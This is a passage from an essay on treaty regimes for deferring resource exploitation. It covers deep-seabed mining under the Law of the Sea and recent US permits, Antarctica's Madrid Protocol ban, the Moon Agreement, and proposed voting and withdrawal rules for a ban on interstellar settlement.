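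Negotiators did not agree on a regime for seabed mining until 1982, in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. President Reagan rejected the convention's mining rules, and although a 1994 agreement rewrote them, the United States still hasn't joined it. The convention created the International Seabed Authority, which can license mining but first has to write detailed regulations.

The 1994 agreement included a rule to stop the Authority from stalling. If a member state announces that a company it sponsors is ready to apply, the Authority has two years to finish the regulations. If it misses that deadline, it must consider the application without them. Nauru made such an announcement in 2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The deadline passed in July 2023 with the regulations unfinished, and the members disagreed about what they had to do. By 2025, more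 than 30 countries favoured a moratorium or a pause.

The company then turned to the US government. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters. They are using a 1980 law that Congress passed as an interim measure until a treaty came into force for the United States, and the law is still in use 46 years later. The government approved the first stage of the company's application to explore. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) calls this the first such certification since Trump took office. The Center and another conservation group sued in September 2026, arguing that officials had illegally kept the documents from the public.

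The Metals Company has also applied for permission to mine. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expected a decision by mid-December. Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification* specifies that this decision concerns certification, which comes before the permit. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a blog post that favours mining, reports that a senior official promised a first mining permit within 12 months. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) warns that companies mining under American authority face growing legal risks. One reason is that the 1982 convention forbids its members, now about 170, to recognise rights to minerals taken outside its system.

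Commercial mining of the deep seabed didn't begin in the half-century after 1969, but the ban did little to prevent it. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, and mining at such depths was unprofitable. Pressure to mine came once a powerful government decided that the minerals were strategic. Asteroid mining looks very similar, in that it also involves a powerful state outside the regime whose domestic law grants rights to its own companies. Interstellar launches have no comparable commercial attraction.

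### Antarctica and the Moon

In 1977 the countries that manage Antarctica agreed to hold back from mining while they negotiated rules for it. In 1988 they finished a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions, but it never came into force because Australia and France refused to support it. In 1991 the same countries agreed on the Madrid Protocol, which replaced the temporary pause with a ban on all mineral activity except scientific research.

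The ban on mining in Antarctica has no expiry date, although people often think it ends in 2048. Until then, it can be changed only if every state with voting rights under the Antarctic Treaty agrees. From 2048, any of those states can call a review conference. An amendment would need a majority of all parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had voting rights in 1991, and all 26 would then have to ratify it. If each were independently 95% likely to ratify, the chance that all of them would is about 26%. Even if all 26 ratified, the ban would continue unless binding rules for mining were already in force.

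At American insistence, the drafters allowed any party to leave on two years' notice if an amendment adopted by a conference still hasn't taken effect after three years. The earliest exit by that route is about 2053. Nobody has had much reason to test these clauses, since thick ice covers nearly all of Antarctica and minerals are cheaper to mine elsewhere.

The parties to the 1979 Moon Agreement promised to set up an international regime for exploiting lunar resources when exploitation was "about to become feasible". They didn't specify who would decide when that was, or whether anyone could mine before the regime existed.

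Opponents in the United States, led by the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, argued that the agreement froze mining until every country had settled the terms. State Department officials replied that it contained no moratorium. The text partly supports both sides. It forbids ownership of resources "in place", which suggests that a company may own them once it has dug them up. But it also promises to create a regime before mining becomes practical, which makes little sense if anyone may start without one. Supporters of an explicit freeze had failed to get it into the text, which favours the State Department's reading.

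The agreement allows scientific missions to use lunar minerals in amounts suited to their needs, so a Moon base could make its own oxygen. A deferral could copy this clause. But only 17 states belong to the agreement, none of which has landed people on the Moon, and the United States, Russia and China never signed. In 1994, ten years after it took effect, the agreement came up for its scheduled review at the United Nations and was not changed.

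### Rules for lifting the ban

The seabed ban is breaking down because the country keenest to mine never accepted it. The Antarctic ban could outlast the reasons for it because so many states can block a change. A deferral of settlement could fail in either way. Countries able to launch probes would have to join at the start, which favours a short clause about other stars over a broad one about resources. Governments would also need a way to lift the ban that one holdout couldn't block forever.

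The drafters could keep the Antarctic default, under which the ban stays until replacement rules are in force, but lower the required majority over time. Under the same assumptions as before, a motion passes 33% of the time if it needs all five powers, 74% if it needs four and 94% if it needs three. The treaty could require all five at the first review, four at the second and three from then on.

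A cautious government might refuse to sign because a reckless one might wait for the threshold to drop. One way to reassure cautious governments would be to lower the threshold only after the scientific panel had certified that the AI and the inspections passed their tests. That would let the panel prolong the ban by withholding certification, so governments would fight over who sits on it.

A settlement deferral also needs a different withdrawal rule from Antarctica's. Three years of waiting and two of notice would give plenty of warning of a mine under the ice, but an industry that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in those five years. A country that gave notice would therefore have to keep its factories open to inspectors, and stop expanding them off Earth, until the notice period ended.
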